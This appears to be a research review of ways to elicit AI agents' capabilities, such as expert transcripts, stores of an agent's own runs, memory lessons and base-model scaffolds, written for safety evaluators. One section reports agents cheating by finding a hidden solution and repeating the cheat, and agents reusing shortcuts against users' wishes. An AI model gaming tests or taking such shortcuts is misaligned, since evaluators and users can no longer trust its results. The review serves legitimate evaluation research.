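The gain was much smaller on ten very long tasks, most of which involved building a small computer game. People recorded the demonstrations for these tasks, and the agent also received online tutorials. With this help, its average score rose from 76.8% to 81.2%. Scores rose on four tasks, fell slightly on three, and were perfect with or without help on the other three. If we treat the ten tasks as a sample from a larger set of similar tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain runs from about −2 to 10 points.

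In one of these tasks, the agent had to set which bullet a game character fires. Without a demonstration, it found the right file but changed only one copy of the character, in the current level. With the demonstration, it changed the reusable template, as the person in the recording had done. The agent could already operate the software, but it didn't know where the change belonged. Under METR's guidelines, that information would probably count as a task-specific hint.

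*Instruction Agent* (2025) reports a similar experiment with human experts. Annotators recorded their mouse clicks, typing and screenshots, and a program turned the recordings into written step-by-step instructions. An agent given these instructions completed 60% of 20 OSWorld tasks that the best agents had all failed. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval is about 36% to 81%. The three agents used for comparison scored 0% because of how the tasks were chosen. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the rest of the agent.

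### One demonstration for a repetitive job

Many office jobs repeat one procedure on different items, so a person can demonstrate it on a few and leave the rest to the agent. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks, such as entering a stack of receipts into an expense form or recording marks for a pile of exam papers.

A demonstration of a single item took around 30 steps and 9 million tokens, mostly for screenshots, which is far too long for a prompt. The researchers therefore stored it as a graph, with steps as nodes and actions as links. The agent always had a text outline of the graph. At every step, it also retrieved the screenshots for the demonstrated step that best matched its planned action, along with the neighbouring steps.

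GPT-5 in a public scaffold, Agent S2.5, processed 25.3% of the items correctly without the demonstration and 41.2% with it. Accuracy improved in all five types of work, including education, where it rose from 0% to 16.2%. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini improved from 7.4% to 18.7%.

Wu and colleagues give no measure of uncertainty, but two of their results suggest how much scores can vary. The same GPT-5 agent, without a demonstration, scored 30.6% on business tasks in the main benchmark results and 40.0% in the comparison with the demonstration. A gain of ten points on one type of work could therefore be noise. The overall gain of 16 points, with an improvement in every type of work and for both models, is more convincing.

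### Transcripts of different tasks

An evaluator's example would normally come from a different task. In *Inference-Time Distillation*, Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave transcripts from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to two weaker models. They used the benchmarks ALFWorld, which consists of household tasks described in text, and AppWorld, where an agent writes code to carry out a user's requests in simulated apps, such as those for email and payments.

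Claude first attempted 500 ALFWorld tasks and 147 AppWorld tasks. The weaker models then attempted separate test tasks, 134 in ALFWorld and 168 in AppWorld. At every step, the scaffold searched Claude's transcripts for steps with a similar goal, plan and reasoning, then added short excerpts from those transcripts to the prompt. It normally retrieved six examples for ALFWorld and three for AppWorld. The control was the same model without examples.

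| Benchmark | Model | Without examples | With examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 18% | 87% | 89% |
| ALFWorld | Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 87% | 89% |
| AppWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 28% | 55% | 83% |
| AppWorld | Llama-3.3-70B | 11% | 32% | 83% |

These gains are too large to be due to chance. If we count each test task as one independent attempt, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4.1-mini's gain is about 60 to 78 points on ALFWorld and 17 to 37 on AppWorld.

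The two weaker models started 32 points apart on ALFWorld and finished level. This suggests that GPT-4.1-mini mostly lacked knowledge of how ALFWorld works, which Claude's transcripts supplied. On AppWorld, the two models remained 23 points apart and both stayed well behind Claude, so the examples apparently couldn't make up for everything the weaker models lacked.

One fixed example can also help. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-4o on the same 168 AppWorld tasks. Adding a single transcript, written by hand by AppWorld's developers, to every prompt raised the success rate from 35.1% to 50.6% and reduced the average number of steps from 21.9 to 14.6. Under the same assumption as before, the 95% confidence interval for the gain in success rate is about 5 to 26 points. GPT-4o did better still with selected transcripts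 of its own earlier successes.

Those GPT-4o transcripts also helped the weaker GPT-4o-mini. With two selected transcripts and some short excerpts, it scored 14.3 points higher than with the handwritten transcript. So an evaluator may gain more by selecting examples for each task than by writing one good example.

Gains on websites were smaller. In *AdaptAgent*, Verma, Kaur and colleagues (2024) gave a GPT-4o agent one human demonstration from the same website as the test task or, in some tests, only from the same broad domain. They compared it with the same agent without a demonstration. They also fine-tuned an open model, CogAgent, to adapt to new sites from two demonstrations. Across both methods and two benchmarks, success rates rose by 3.4 to 7.2 percentage points. Because the agents' initial success rates were low, these were relative increases of 21% to 66%. For the GPT-4o agent, demonstrations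 that included screenshots worked better than text alone.

One of the two benchmarks, Mind2Web, counts a task as a success only if every step matches the one a person took, so an agent that finds another valid route fails. Part of any gain on Mind2Web may therefore come from imitating how people use a site rather than from getting better at the task.

### LMAct and hundreds of examples

The studies above gave agents a handful of examples at a time. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed LMAct to test the effect of many more, varying the number of expert episodes in the prompt from 0 to 512, with contexts of up to 1 million tokens. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three versions of Gemini, GPT-4o, o1-mini, o1-preview and o1.

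For each setting, a model played 100 episodes of up to 100 steps. The examples came from the same game or control task as the test, but the test episodes started from different positions. The prompt did not explain the rules or the goal, so a model had to infer them from the examples, any list of legal actions, or what it already knew.

| Task | Expert | Effect of expert episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe against a random opponent | A program that plays perfectly | With a text board, o1-mini and o1-preview improved and reached expert level at 256 episodes; the models outside the o1 family barely beat random play |
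| Moving to a target on a grid | A shortest path | Gemini models improved steadily when given coordinates; with a map in text characters, most models got worse |
| Simple crosswords | The known solutions | Little effect on most models; o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash got worse |
| Chess against a very weak program | The strongest version of Stockfish | Almost none; models lost most games |
| The shooting game Phoenix | Recordings of another AI system | A slight gain from the first episode for every model except o1, and none from more |
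| Making a simulated cheetah run | Recordings of another AI system | A gain from one or two episodes for every model except o1-mini, then a decline |

Many examples helped most clearly in tic-tac-toe and on the grid, where the expert's choices follow simple rules. A solved crossword, by contrast, contains few of the words needed for the next one. o1 and o1-preview could already solve most of the crosswords, so they also had little room to improve.

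The cheetah task gives the best evidence that models can learn more than the format from an example, because nearly all the models already produced legal actions without any examples. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached about half the expert's score.

Several features of the experiment limit what we can conclude about large numbers of examples. Few models could read hundreds of episodes on every task. GPT-4o and o1 had room for only one episode of Phoenix, and the researchers tested Claude with only one example because of usage limits. They also chose each model's prompt format in trials with one episode, which may have favoured formats that suit short prompts. With 100 test episodes, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of around 10 percentage points, so small gains would be hard to detect.

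Ruoss and colleagues describe the scores as lower bounds. All the models date from 2024, and developers have since trained their models much more heavily on interactive tasks, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current agents perform. Additional examples may still help little, but nobody appears to have published a rerun with current models.

### Expert episodes in BALROG

*BALROG* (2024) introduced a set of six game environments that range from simple navigation to NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. The paper's results come from agents that were given no examples. In December 2024, the contributor BartekCupial (2024) added a few-shot mode that puts expert episodes in the prompt.

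The evaluator chooses how many episodes to include. The software formats them as an earlier conversation in which the game's observations are the user's messages and the expert's actions are the model's replies. It marks the start and end of each episode, then signals that the model's own turn has begun. The model may continue the expert's moves more readily in this format than if the transcript were quoted inside one long message, because the moves appear as its own earlier replies. No published experiment compares the two formats in BALROG.

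BALROG loads every chosen episode in full, which gets expensive in a long game such as NetHack, though evaluators can turn on caching to reduce the cost. For TextWorld, a set of text adventures, the software avoids examples that contain the solution to the test game. For NetHack, BartekCupial suggested using examples that show the same type of character the agent is about to play.

The announcement of BALROG's few-shot mode contained no scores, and there appear to be no published results from it. Evaluators can use the mode to test whether expert episodes help, but it has provided no evidence yet.

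### An early method for computer control

Researchers have put whole transcripts in agents' prompts since at least *Synapse* (2023), a method for agents that use websites and other software. Before each task, Synapse searched a store of completed attempts for ones with a similar task description and starting screen. It then put these in the prompt in full, followed by the agent's own steps.

Web pages contain a lot of code irrelevant to the task, so the language model first reduced each page to the relevant parts. Gupta and colleagues point out that page size was the main difficulty in the tasks of that period. The tasks had few steps, so a shortened transcript could fit in the prompt. AppWorld tasks have more steps, and in Gupta and colleagues' tests each additional full transcript added about 100,000 tokens to an attempt.

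The newer studies use step-by-step retrieval to address this problem. An evaluator who uses Synapse should also test the cleaned-up pages without any examples, because shorter input might help on its own.

### The missing test by an evaluator

As of December 2026, no evaluator appears to have published a test of how expert transcripts, or transcripts from earlier evaluations, affect a frontier agent's score. METR included a short demonstration in its 2024 prompt for the base version of GPT-4, but did so to get the agent working. The published experiments come from university researchers and companies that wanted better or cheaper agents. Most of these experiments cover computer use, websites and apps. There seem to be no comparable results for hacking or AI research, two of the areas that safety evaluators care about most.

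The UK AI Security Institute's checklist for elicitation experiments would suit a test of whether expert transcripts improve agents' performance. It includes an appropriate baseline, a pilot study and precautions against data leakage. Researchers at the institute share negative results internally, so they may have tried example transcripts without publishing the outcome.

A convincing test would need enough attempts to detect the expected gain. For an 80% chance of detecting an increase in success rate from 50% to 70%, an evaluator would need about 90 attempts with the example and 90 without. Detecting an increase from 50% to 55% would require almost 1,600 of each. Using the same tasks in both conditions reduces these numbers because differences in task difficulty partly cancel out. A small gain is still likely to go unnoticed in a set of a few dozen hacking tasks.

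### When expert examples have helped

In most of the successful experiments, the agent could carry out the individual steps but didn't know which ones the job required. Tencent's agent, for example, could click the right buttons once it knew which character to edit. In chess, by contrast, the models in LMAct often failed to choose a legal move even when the prompt listed the legal moves, and adding expert games didn't correct this. An example also can't help an agent that already succeeds every time. For both reasons, the gains of 27 and 69 points for GPT-4.1-mini probably overstate what a leading model would gain on familiar tasks.

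The examples also need to contain the steps that the agent is missing. Sarukkai and colleagues looked at 53 AppWorld tasks that Claude solved but GPT-4.1-mini failed, despite having examples. They asked another model to find the cause of each failure, and it found one in 48 cases. In 33 of those, the examples had not shown something essential, such as how to use a particular function or handle an error. A model's explanation of a failure isn't always reliable, but this one is consistent with GPT-4.1-mini's higher score when it had more examples to search. On ALFWorld, it scored 83.6% with 100 of Claude's transcripts and 87% with all 500.

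More examples in the prompt helped only up to a point. GPT-4.1-mini's score on ALFWorld rose from 75% with one retrieved example to 86% with four, then stayed between 86% and 88% with up to ten. Its score on AppWorld peaked at 57% with five examples. These limits are much lower than the hundreds of examples that improved classification in experiments by Bertsch and colleagues.

How the scaffold presents an example can also affect performance. Tencent's researchers found that a full demonstration could confuse their agent about its progress, and it would follow steps from later stages. Showing only the current subtask in detail avoided this. The researchers had also trained the agent with demonstrations that fitted the situation, contradicted it or were irrelevant to it. Some of the benefit may depend on this training, although they saw a similar improvement on the ten long tasks with Kimi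 K2.6, a model they had not trained.

Examples from other tasks help most when they demonstrate a widely applicable procedure. *FailForge* (2026) provides evidence from coding, though with written guidance instead of transcripts. It gave an agent one more attempt at software tasks the agent had failed, with either a hint tailored to the problem or a "skill", a more general procedure for investigating it. When the guidance matched the task, hints rescued more attempts than skills did. When the guidance came from another task in the same code collection, skills kept 59.3% of their successes and hints only 20.8%. No comparison group retried without guidance, so some of the successes may be due to luck.

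Transcripts can help agents use unfamiliar tools. Gupta and colleagues found that transcripts improved GPT-4o's results on a harder set of AppWorld tasks involving apps that none of the transcripts showed. The agent could presumably reuse general habits, such as looking up how an app works before using it.

Transfer between tasks is less certain for long jobs on a desktop computer. Tencent's researchers collected 45 human demonstrations of tasks related but not identical to the test tasks, and tried ten of them in a pilot. The demonstrations helped overall only after the researchers repeated the relevant part to match the number of items in the new task. That adjustment tells the agent how many items to process, which it would otherwise have to work out. Even then, the results were too unstable for the researchers to publish a score.

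## Can an agent's own earlier runs replace expert transcripts?

An evaluator without expert transcripts can have the agent attempt practice tasks and use its successful attempts as examples for later tasks. On short tasks with a reliable scorer, this has worked better than a small fixed set of human examples. The results are much less consistent when the agent must judge its own success, or when a model turns the runs into general lessons.

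### The loop

1. Start a store with a few successful transcripts, usually written by people.
2. Give the agent a practice task.
3. At each step, find the stored transcripts most similar to the current situation and put excerpts from them in the prompt.
4. When the attempt ends, score it.
5. If it succeeded, add its transcript to the store. If it failed, discard it.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the remaining practice tasks.
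7. Freeze the store and run the test tasks, using step 3 only.

To measure similarity, a separate model converts each text into a list of numbers, and the scaffold compares the lists.

The loop can reinforce itself, because each success may help the agent solve a harder practice task. But an agent that fails every practice task adds nothing to its store, so the loop can't start without some successes.

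### Results on three benchmarks

*Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) tested this loop with GPT-4o-mini before the experiments with Claude's transcripts. The tests used household tasks from ALFWorld, database questions from InterCode-SQL, and Wordcraft, a game in which the agent combines elements to make new ones. The baseline was the same agent and retrieval method with only human examples in the store. The scores are averages over five runs.

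| Benchmark | Practice tasks | Test tasks | Human examples | Baseline | After practice | Best result with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 3,500 | 134 | 18 | 73% | 89% | 93% |
| InterCode-SQL | 800 | 234 | 10 | 75% | 79% | 82% |
| Wordcraft | 4,000 | 500 | 4 | 55% | 64% | 72% |

The gain on ALFWorld was about as large as the gain from a better model. GPT-4o scored 88% with the human examples alone.

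Most of the improvement came early. On ALFWorld the agent reached 84% after 100 practice tasks, so it gained 11 of the 16 points from fewer than 3% of the tasks. As the store grows, the agent retrieves each new transcript less often, and some additions lowered the score.

The experiment shows that many of an agent's own transcripts can be better than a few human ones, but it doesn't show that a single agent transcript is as useful as a single human one. Sarukkai and colleagues also tried Wordcraft with an empty store. Scores rose with practice, but even after 4,000 tasks they stayed below those of the version that started with human examples. A few expert transcripts may therefore still be worth recording.

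Practice may mainly have made the agent more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally. With human examples alone, it solved 87% of the ALFWorld tasks at least once in two attempts and 92% at least once in three. After practice, it solved 89% in a single attempt. The pattern was similar on the other two benchmarks.

Stored transcripts that revealed the layout of the databases could also explain the whole gain on InterCode-SQL. The researchers divided the questions between practice and test at random, so both sets may contain questions about the same databases. A hand-written agent for this benchmark scored 73% without information about the layout and 84% with it.

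An evaluator who can fine-tune the model can use the same transcripts as training data. Fine-tuned this way, GPT-4o-mini scored 96% on ALFWorld, 79% on InterCode-SQL and 74% on Wordcraft, close to the best results from examples in the prompt.

### Selecting better examples

Identical practice procedures produced stores of different quality, because an early success influences which later tasks the agent solves and how. Sarukkai and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they built five stores in parallel and periodically replaced the worst with a copy of the best. In the second, they scored every transcript τ by what happened when the agent retrieved it:

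Q(τ) = Σ oᵢ fᵢ(τ) / Σ fᵢ(τ)

Here fᵢ(τ) is the number of times the agent retrieved transcript τ during task i, and oᵢ is 1 if the agent solved that task and 0 if it didn't. If the agent retrieved a transcript eight times during tasks it solved and four times during tasks it failed, the transcript's score is 8/12, or 0.67. For each practice task, the researchers kept the successful transcript with the highest score across the five stores.

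Replacing whole stores helped on ALFWorld but not on the other two benchmarks. Scoring individual transcripts helped more on InterCode-SQL and Wordcraft, where it raised the success rate from 64% to 72%. Both methods need five times as many model calls during practice. The score Q also measures only correlation, so a transcript that the agent retrieves mostly for easy tasks can look useful even if it doesn't help. Comparing transcripts of the same practice task reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

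### A forerunner from 2023

The idea of improving an agent through its own record is older than these experiments. In 2023, Brooks, Walls and colleagues applied it to policy iteration in *Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration*. Policy iteration is a standard method from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. It alternates between estimating how well the current behaviour works and choosing actions that should work better.

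Their agent kept all its attempts, including failures, along with the rewards. Before each move, the language model used this record to simulate what would follow from every possible action. It predicted the rewards and the next states, and chose the later simulated actions by imitating recent attempts. The value of an action a in state s was

Q(s, a) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the predicted rewards and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the value of later ones. In one task, the agent moves along eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and earns a reward of 1 if it declares that it has reached the goal at position 4. From position 2, it can move right twice and then declare. With γ = 0.8, that plan is worth 0.8², or 0.64. If it first moves left, the best it can get is 0.8⁴, or 0.41, so it moves right. The improved attempt then enters the record and improves later simulations.

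Brooks and colleagues tested five models on six small tasks, and only the largest version of Codex learned consistently. The method also needs a short list of possible actions, because the model has to simulate each one. That rules out most work at a command line, where an agent can type almost anything. Later methods skip the simulation but still keep a growing record of attempts.

### Lessons instead of transcripts

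Other systems store short lessons a model wrote about earlier runs. In Reflexion (2023), the agent writes down what went wrong and tries the same task again. ExpeL carries lessons over to different tasks. According to *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a model adds, edits and votes on ExpeL's lessons, and a lesson disappears when its count falls to zero.

Later methods store other kinds of text. *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) extracts routines that recur across tasks, and *ReasoningBank* (2025) extracts strategies from both successes and failures.

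Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, directly compared transcripts with lessons. They tested three open-weight models on ALFWorld, a shopping website and a set of simulated science tasks. Each agent practised for ten rounds and was then tested with its memory fixed. The table gives the average over the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

| What the agent could use | Average success rate |
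|---|---|
| No memory | 40.6% |
| Stored transcripts | 53.5% |
| Stored lessons | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Stored transcripts, with temporary guidance when useful | 59.9% |

Transcripts did better than lessons in seven of the nine combinations. Wang and colleagues suggest that a mistaken lesson influences later runs, and the model then draws new lessons from those runs that repeat the mistake. In their own method, the last row of the table, the model writes guidance for the current task and discards it afterwards. When they stored this guidance instead, the ALFWorld score of the weakest model, Llama-4-Scout, fell from 54.7% to 26.7%. A stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, lost only 3.3 points.

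Lessons have also done little for some leading models. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. It scored 64.2% without memory, 64.0% with Agent Workflow Memory and 64.4% with ReasoningBank, even though both methods received the official results and reference answers while building their memories. On a long series of software tasks, both methods helped at first but later lowered the agent's score below what it achieved without memory.

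The researchers' method, Hippo, reached 72.9%. It has the agent attempt each learning task eight times, compares the attempts, and records when a lesson applies. It also merges overlapping lessons and removes outdated ones. After 400 of the software tasks, its memory held 83 entries, compared with 665 for ReasoningBank.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStream*, found small and uneven effects when agents had to judge their own work. They tried five memory and skill methods on 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks. The average change was −0.6 points for GPT-5.4, +2.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and +1.2 for Claude Opus 4.7. They conclude that only sufficiently capable models benefit. That conclusion is tentative because only one of the three models got worse and chance could explain differences of this size. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4's score with one method had a standard deviation of 36 points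 across three task orders.

Some systems turn experience or general knowledge into skills, which are packages of written instructions for a type of task. In *SkillsBench* (2026), agents wrote skills that fresh agents used in a separate session. The fresh agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than agents without skills, while skills curated by people raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) had more success with self-written skills, but human-written ones were still better.

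Repeated revision may close this gap. In *Skill∞* (2026), automatically improved skills scored 60.7% on 83 SkillsBench tasks, compared with 56.4% for human-curated skills and 45.5% for no skills. The lead over human-curated skills is fewer than four tasks.

A score can also improve for reasons unrelated to the memory's content. Song and colleagues cite research in which replacing condensed experience with meaningless symbols did not consistently reduce success. A convincing experiment should therefore include a control group that receives irrelevant text of the same length.

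### Wrong, lucky and rule-breaking successes

The loop depends on the scorer that decides which runs to keep. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared different filters on three agents built on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about medical records, one predicted the path of a car, and one identified attacks on a computer network.

| Runs added to the store | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
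|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed initial store) | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every one of the agent's runs led to worse performance than adding none. Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, even when that output was wrong. If an agent copies a mistake and stores the result, it becomes more likely to repeat the mistake.

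Deleting bad examples afterwards also requires a good scorer. When the researchers removed records that had often led to poor results, the network agent's score rose from 63.3% to 67.7% with the strict check but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% with the language model as judge.

Even an official scorer can accept bad examples. Song and colleagues found that WebArena's scorer accepted answers such as "N/A" from agents that had not finished searching or whose tools had failed. When the correct answer is that no result exists, the scorer counts giving up early as a success, and the agent may learn to give up on later tasks. Hippo avoids some of these cases by also having a model judge the agent's reasoning. Without that check, success rates fell on all five websites, and fell most on the map site, where such lucky answers were most common.

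Some runs succeed because the agent broke the rules. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) placed the hidden solution to a word game where agents could find it. Three of the five models tested eventually cheated when they kept a memory of earlier games, though they often needed several games to discover how. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again.

Selecting successful runs makes this problem worse, because runs that cheat can count as successes. Suppose an agent solves 20% of its practice tasks honestly, cheats successfully on 5% and fails the rest. If only the successful runs are stored, cheating makes up 5% of all runs but 20% of the stored transcripts. The same thing can happen without deliberate cheating. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that agents reused shortcuts from their memory because these had scored well, even when the shortcuts worked against what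 the user wanted. An evaluator should therefore check successful transcripts for cheating and shortcuts before storing them.

### Retrieval on unfamiliar tasks

A retrieval program normally returns the nearest examples it has, even if none of them is relevant. Tasks described in similar words can also need different solutions. Xiong and colleagues found stored runs that looked like good matches but gave the agent little useful guidance.

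Storing several kinds of task in one memory can turn a gain into a loss. ACE, one of the methods in AgentStream, builds a single growing set of strategies and puts it in the prompt. It raised scores by 2.3 points on average when each benchmark had its own memory, but lowered them by 1.3 points when tasks from all six benchmarks shared one. A-Mem, which retrieves only the notes that seem relevant, gained about 2 points in both cases. An evaluator could go further and give the agent no example when the best match falls below a minimum similarity.

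This weakness matters for safety tests because the final tasks should differ from those used in development, and the more they differ, the less the agent's earlier runs will help. An expert transcript for an unfamiliar type of task may still be useful when the agent has no similar runs of its own.

### What learning across tasks does to a score

In its 2024 experiment on post-training, METR left out Reflexion and a similar method, Language Agent Tree Search. Both assume that an agent can submit several answers and get feedback on each, which METR's tasks did not allow. That objection applies to any method that needs the result of a test task to improve, but not to a store of earlier runs that the evaluator builds on practice tasks and freezes before the test.

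Let xₙ be the nth of N test tasks, D a frozen store, and Dₙ₋₁ a store that the agent has updated after each of the first n − 1 test tasks. The two kinds of test measure different things:

Score with a frozen store = (1/N) Σ P(success | xₙ, D)

Score with learning during the test = (1/N) Σ P(success | xₙ, Dₙ₋₁)

The first is an ordinary score under a fixed elicitation. The second also depends on the number and order of the tasks. Suppose an agent faces several near-identical tasks and solves each 20% of the time before it has stored a success, and 90% of the time afterwards. If it starts afresh on every task, its expected score is 20%. If it learns during the test, its expected score is 27% on two tasks and 59% on ten, although the model and the method are the same.

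Real benchmarks contain such near-repeats. One WebArena task required the agent to create a software project and add two members. Hippo derived a lesson from eight attempts, only one of which succeeded. The agent then succeeded in all eight attempts at each of four similar tasks, whereas it succeeded in none without memory.

Agent Workflow Memory can use routines prepared beforehand or add new ones after each test task. *Evo-Memory* (2025) turns existing datasets into sequences of tasks to measure how well agents learn from experience. That is reasonable to measure, but comparing the result with the score of an agent that starts every task afresh is misleading. The comparison is even less fair if the scorer uses the test's answer key to choose what the agent remembers, as Xiong and colleagues' strictest filter did.

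Learning during a test also makes the results harder to analyse. The usual confidence intervals and the pass@k formula assume independent attempts, but here one early success can affect dozens of later tasks. The evaluator would need to repeat the whole set of tasks in several orders, starting with an empty memory each time, and treat each repetition as one observation.

The budget B should include practice runs. At the UK AI Security Institute's average of about $10 per long hacking attempt, 100 practice runs would cost only around $1,000. Finding enough suitable tasks may be harder. METR's time-horizon collection has 228 tasks, while Sarukkai and colleagues used thousands for practice on two of their three benchmarks.

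Song and colleagues argue that a learning method should have to beat plain retries given a comparable budget and the same feedback. Across four of the WebArena sites, GPT-5.6 Sol without memory succeeded on 64.3% of single attempts and solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. That 9.3-point gain is close to Hippo's 8.7-point improvement across all five sites. However, Hippo improved the average single attempt, which helps more when a user can't tell which of eight attempts worked.

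Which score is relevant to safety depends on the threat. A criminal who attacks many similar networks can reuse what worked on earlier ones, so a test that allows learning between tasks may be realistic. A test that gives the agent a fixed set of practice runs better represents an attacker who has one chance at an unfamiliar target.

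## Can the opening steps of a transcript turn a base model into an agent?

A base model only continues text, so an evaluator can give it the opening steps of an attempt at the task and let it write the rest. In October 2026, Qin and colleagues used this method on six base models, which solved between 4% and 39% of a set of real programming tasks without any change to their weights. The opening steps account for only part of that result, and some of their benefit may come from work on the task that they already contained.

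### Why base models fail in ordinary scaffolds

*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin et al., 2026), a study from NVIDIA, tested six base models on SWE-bench Verified, giving them only the task description. Five solved no tasks, although their post-trained versions solve 39% to 81%. The sixth, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, solved 20.2%, probably because it was already familiar with agent formats.

The researchers also examined failures at a single step by giving a base model a transcript that ended with the label for the agent's next action. In 48% of cases the model wrote ordinary prose instead of a command, and in over half of those it went on to invent the tool's output or a message from the user. Real transcripts contain both, so this is a reasonable way to continue one. Adding an instruction to make exactly one edit didn't solve the problem. Most of the replies that the scaffold still couldn't read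 just repeated the instruction.

Writing the first characters of the command for the model helped more. In a small test, the share of replies that contained a readable command rose from 27% to 50%, and the share that edited the code from 10% to 27%. Letting the model write a short plan first made things worse, because the plan gave it more text to continue.

### How ASAP runs a base model

Qin and colleagues call their method ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation). It treats the whole attempt as one growing document:

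1. The scaffold puts three opening steps from another model's attempt at the same task in the prompt.
2. It adds the heading "Thinking", and the base model writes some reasoning and one command.
3. It stops the model at the tag that closes the command, so the model has no chance to invent the output.
4. It runs the command and adds the real output to the document.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the agent submits, gets stuck in a loop or reaches the limit of 30 steps.

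For each task, the opening steps come from a run by one of three instruction-following models, chosen at random: Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 or MiniMax M2.7. Every base model gets the same opening steps for that task.

The scaffold also gives two kinds of hint, each at most once per attempt. If the agent submits before editing any source file, the scaffold rejects the submission and points out that an edit is needed. A second such submission ends the attempt. If the agent keeps repeating an action, the scaffold blocks the repetition and suggests a different approach. It ends the attempt if the agent does this again. Neither hint is specific to the task, so under METR's guidelines both would probably count as corrections of spurious failures.

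The document's layout matters a great deal. Qin and colleagues compared four formats on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with three runs per task. JSON is a strict data format full of brackets and quotation marks, Markdown is plain text with simple headings, and XML marks the start and end of each part with tags. ASAP uses Markdown for the reasoning and XML tags for commands and their output.

| Format | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, first-attempt success | MiMo-V2.5, first-attempt success |
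|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.3% | 14.7% |
| Markdown | 21.7% | 30.7% |
| XML | 27.0% | 38.0% |
| Markdown and XML | 33.0% | 42.0% |

The best format thus scored 27 to 29 percentage points higher than the worst. An evaluator who had tried only JSON would have concluded that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B could hardly act as an agent. A poor format may also be part of the reason METR measured only 5% for the base version of GPT-4 in 2024.

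### What the opening steps add

On the same 100 tasks, Qin and colleagues varied the length of the opening and kept the format and the hints.

| Opening steps | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, first attempt | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, at least once in three | MiMo-V2.5, first attempt | MiMo-V2.5, at least once in three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0% | 41.0% | 28.0% | 46.0% |
| 1 | 27.7% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 53.0% |
| 3 | 33.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 59.0% |

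Three opening steps raised first-attempt success by 9 points for Qwen and 14 for MiMo. The researchers give no confidence intervals. With three runs on each of 100 tasks, luck could explain a difference of four points, but probably not the whole rise in both models.

Even without an opening, the two models solved about a quarter of the tasks. The format and the hints were therefore enough to make these two models work as agents, and the opening improved their performance. They were also the two strongest of the six on this benchmark, and nobody has published the same test for weaker ones. We also don't know whether ASAP would enable the five models that solved nothing in Yu and colleagues' test to solve any tasks, because Qin and colleagues did not include any of them.

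The openings stop at three steps because some longer ones showed parts of the correct patch (the code change that solves the task). The researchers checked that the three-step openings did not reveal the solution, but these openings may still list the project's files or open one that turns out to be relevant.

### Learned protocol or exploration already done?

Like an example transcript, an opening can convey the format, good working habits and facts, but the facts in an opening are about the task being tested. Qin and colleagues describe the opening mainly as guidance on the protocol, meaning the order of turns and how to call tools.

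Their own figures give some reason to doubt that format is the whole explanation. A single step already shows the complete format, with reasoning, a command and its output, so if only format mattered, the first step should have brought most of the gain. Instead, the second and third steps brought 5.3 of Qwen's 9 points and 10 of MiMo's 14. Another reason for doubt is that an agent that starts without an opening soon has its own steps to imitate.

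This argument isn't conclusive. Repeating a pattern can strengthen its effect, as the Bayesian account of in-context learning predicts, and the differences between neighbouring lengths are small enough for noise to matter. Some evidence also points the other way. Qin and colleagues trained an unnamed 30-billion-parameter model, and at one point in its training 97% of its tool calls were valid, but it solved only 10% of the tasks even with a three-step opening. A few steps of exploration clearly aren't enough for a model that lacks the other skills.

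The researchers repeated the test with new openings that GLM-5.3-Flash had produced for the same 100 tasks. First-attempt success rose by 1 point for Qwen and 2.3 for MiMo, while success in at least one of three attempts fell by 2 points for Qwen and 3 for MiMo. So the results don't depend on one particular set of openings. But both sets came from capable models that had explored the tasks being tested, so both could contain the same useful facts.

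An opening from a different task would separate the explanations better, because it would keep the format and the general habits but remove the exploration. Qin and colleagues don't report such a test, so we can't say how much of the 9 or 14 points would remain.

Yu and colleagues tested a much longer opening. They replayed successful transcripts and ran the task's tests after every change to the code to find the decisive step, the first one after which the tests passed. A base model then took over just before that step and had three steps to finish. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model, which had solved nothing from the task description alone, succeeded at least once in eight attempts from 68% of the 98 starting points. The much weaker Nemotron Nano did so from 18%. By then another model had found the fault and possibly written most of the repair, so these figures measure only whether a base model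 can finish a task that another model has started.

### Results on other tasks

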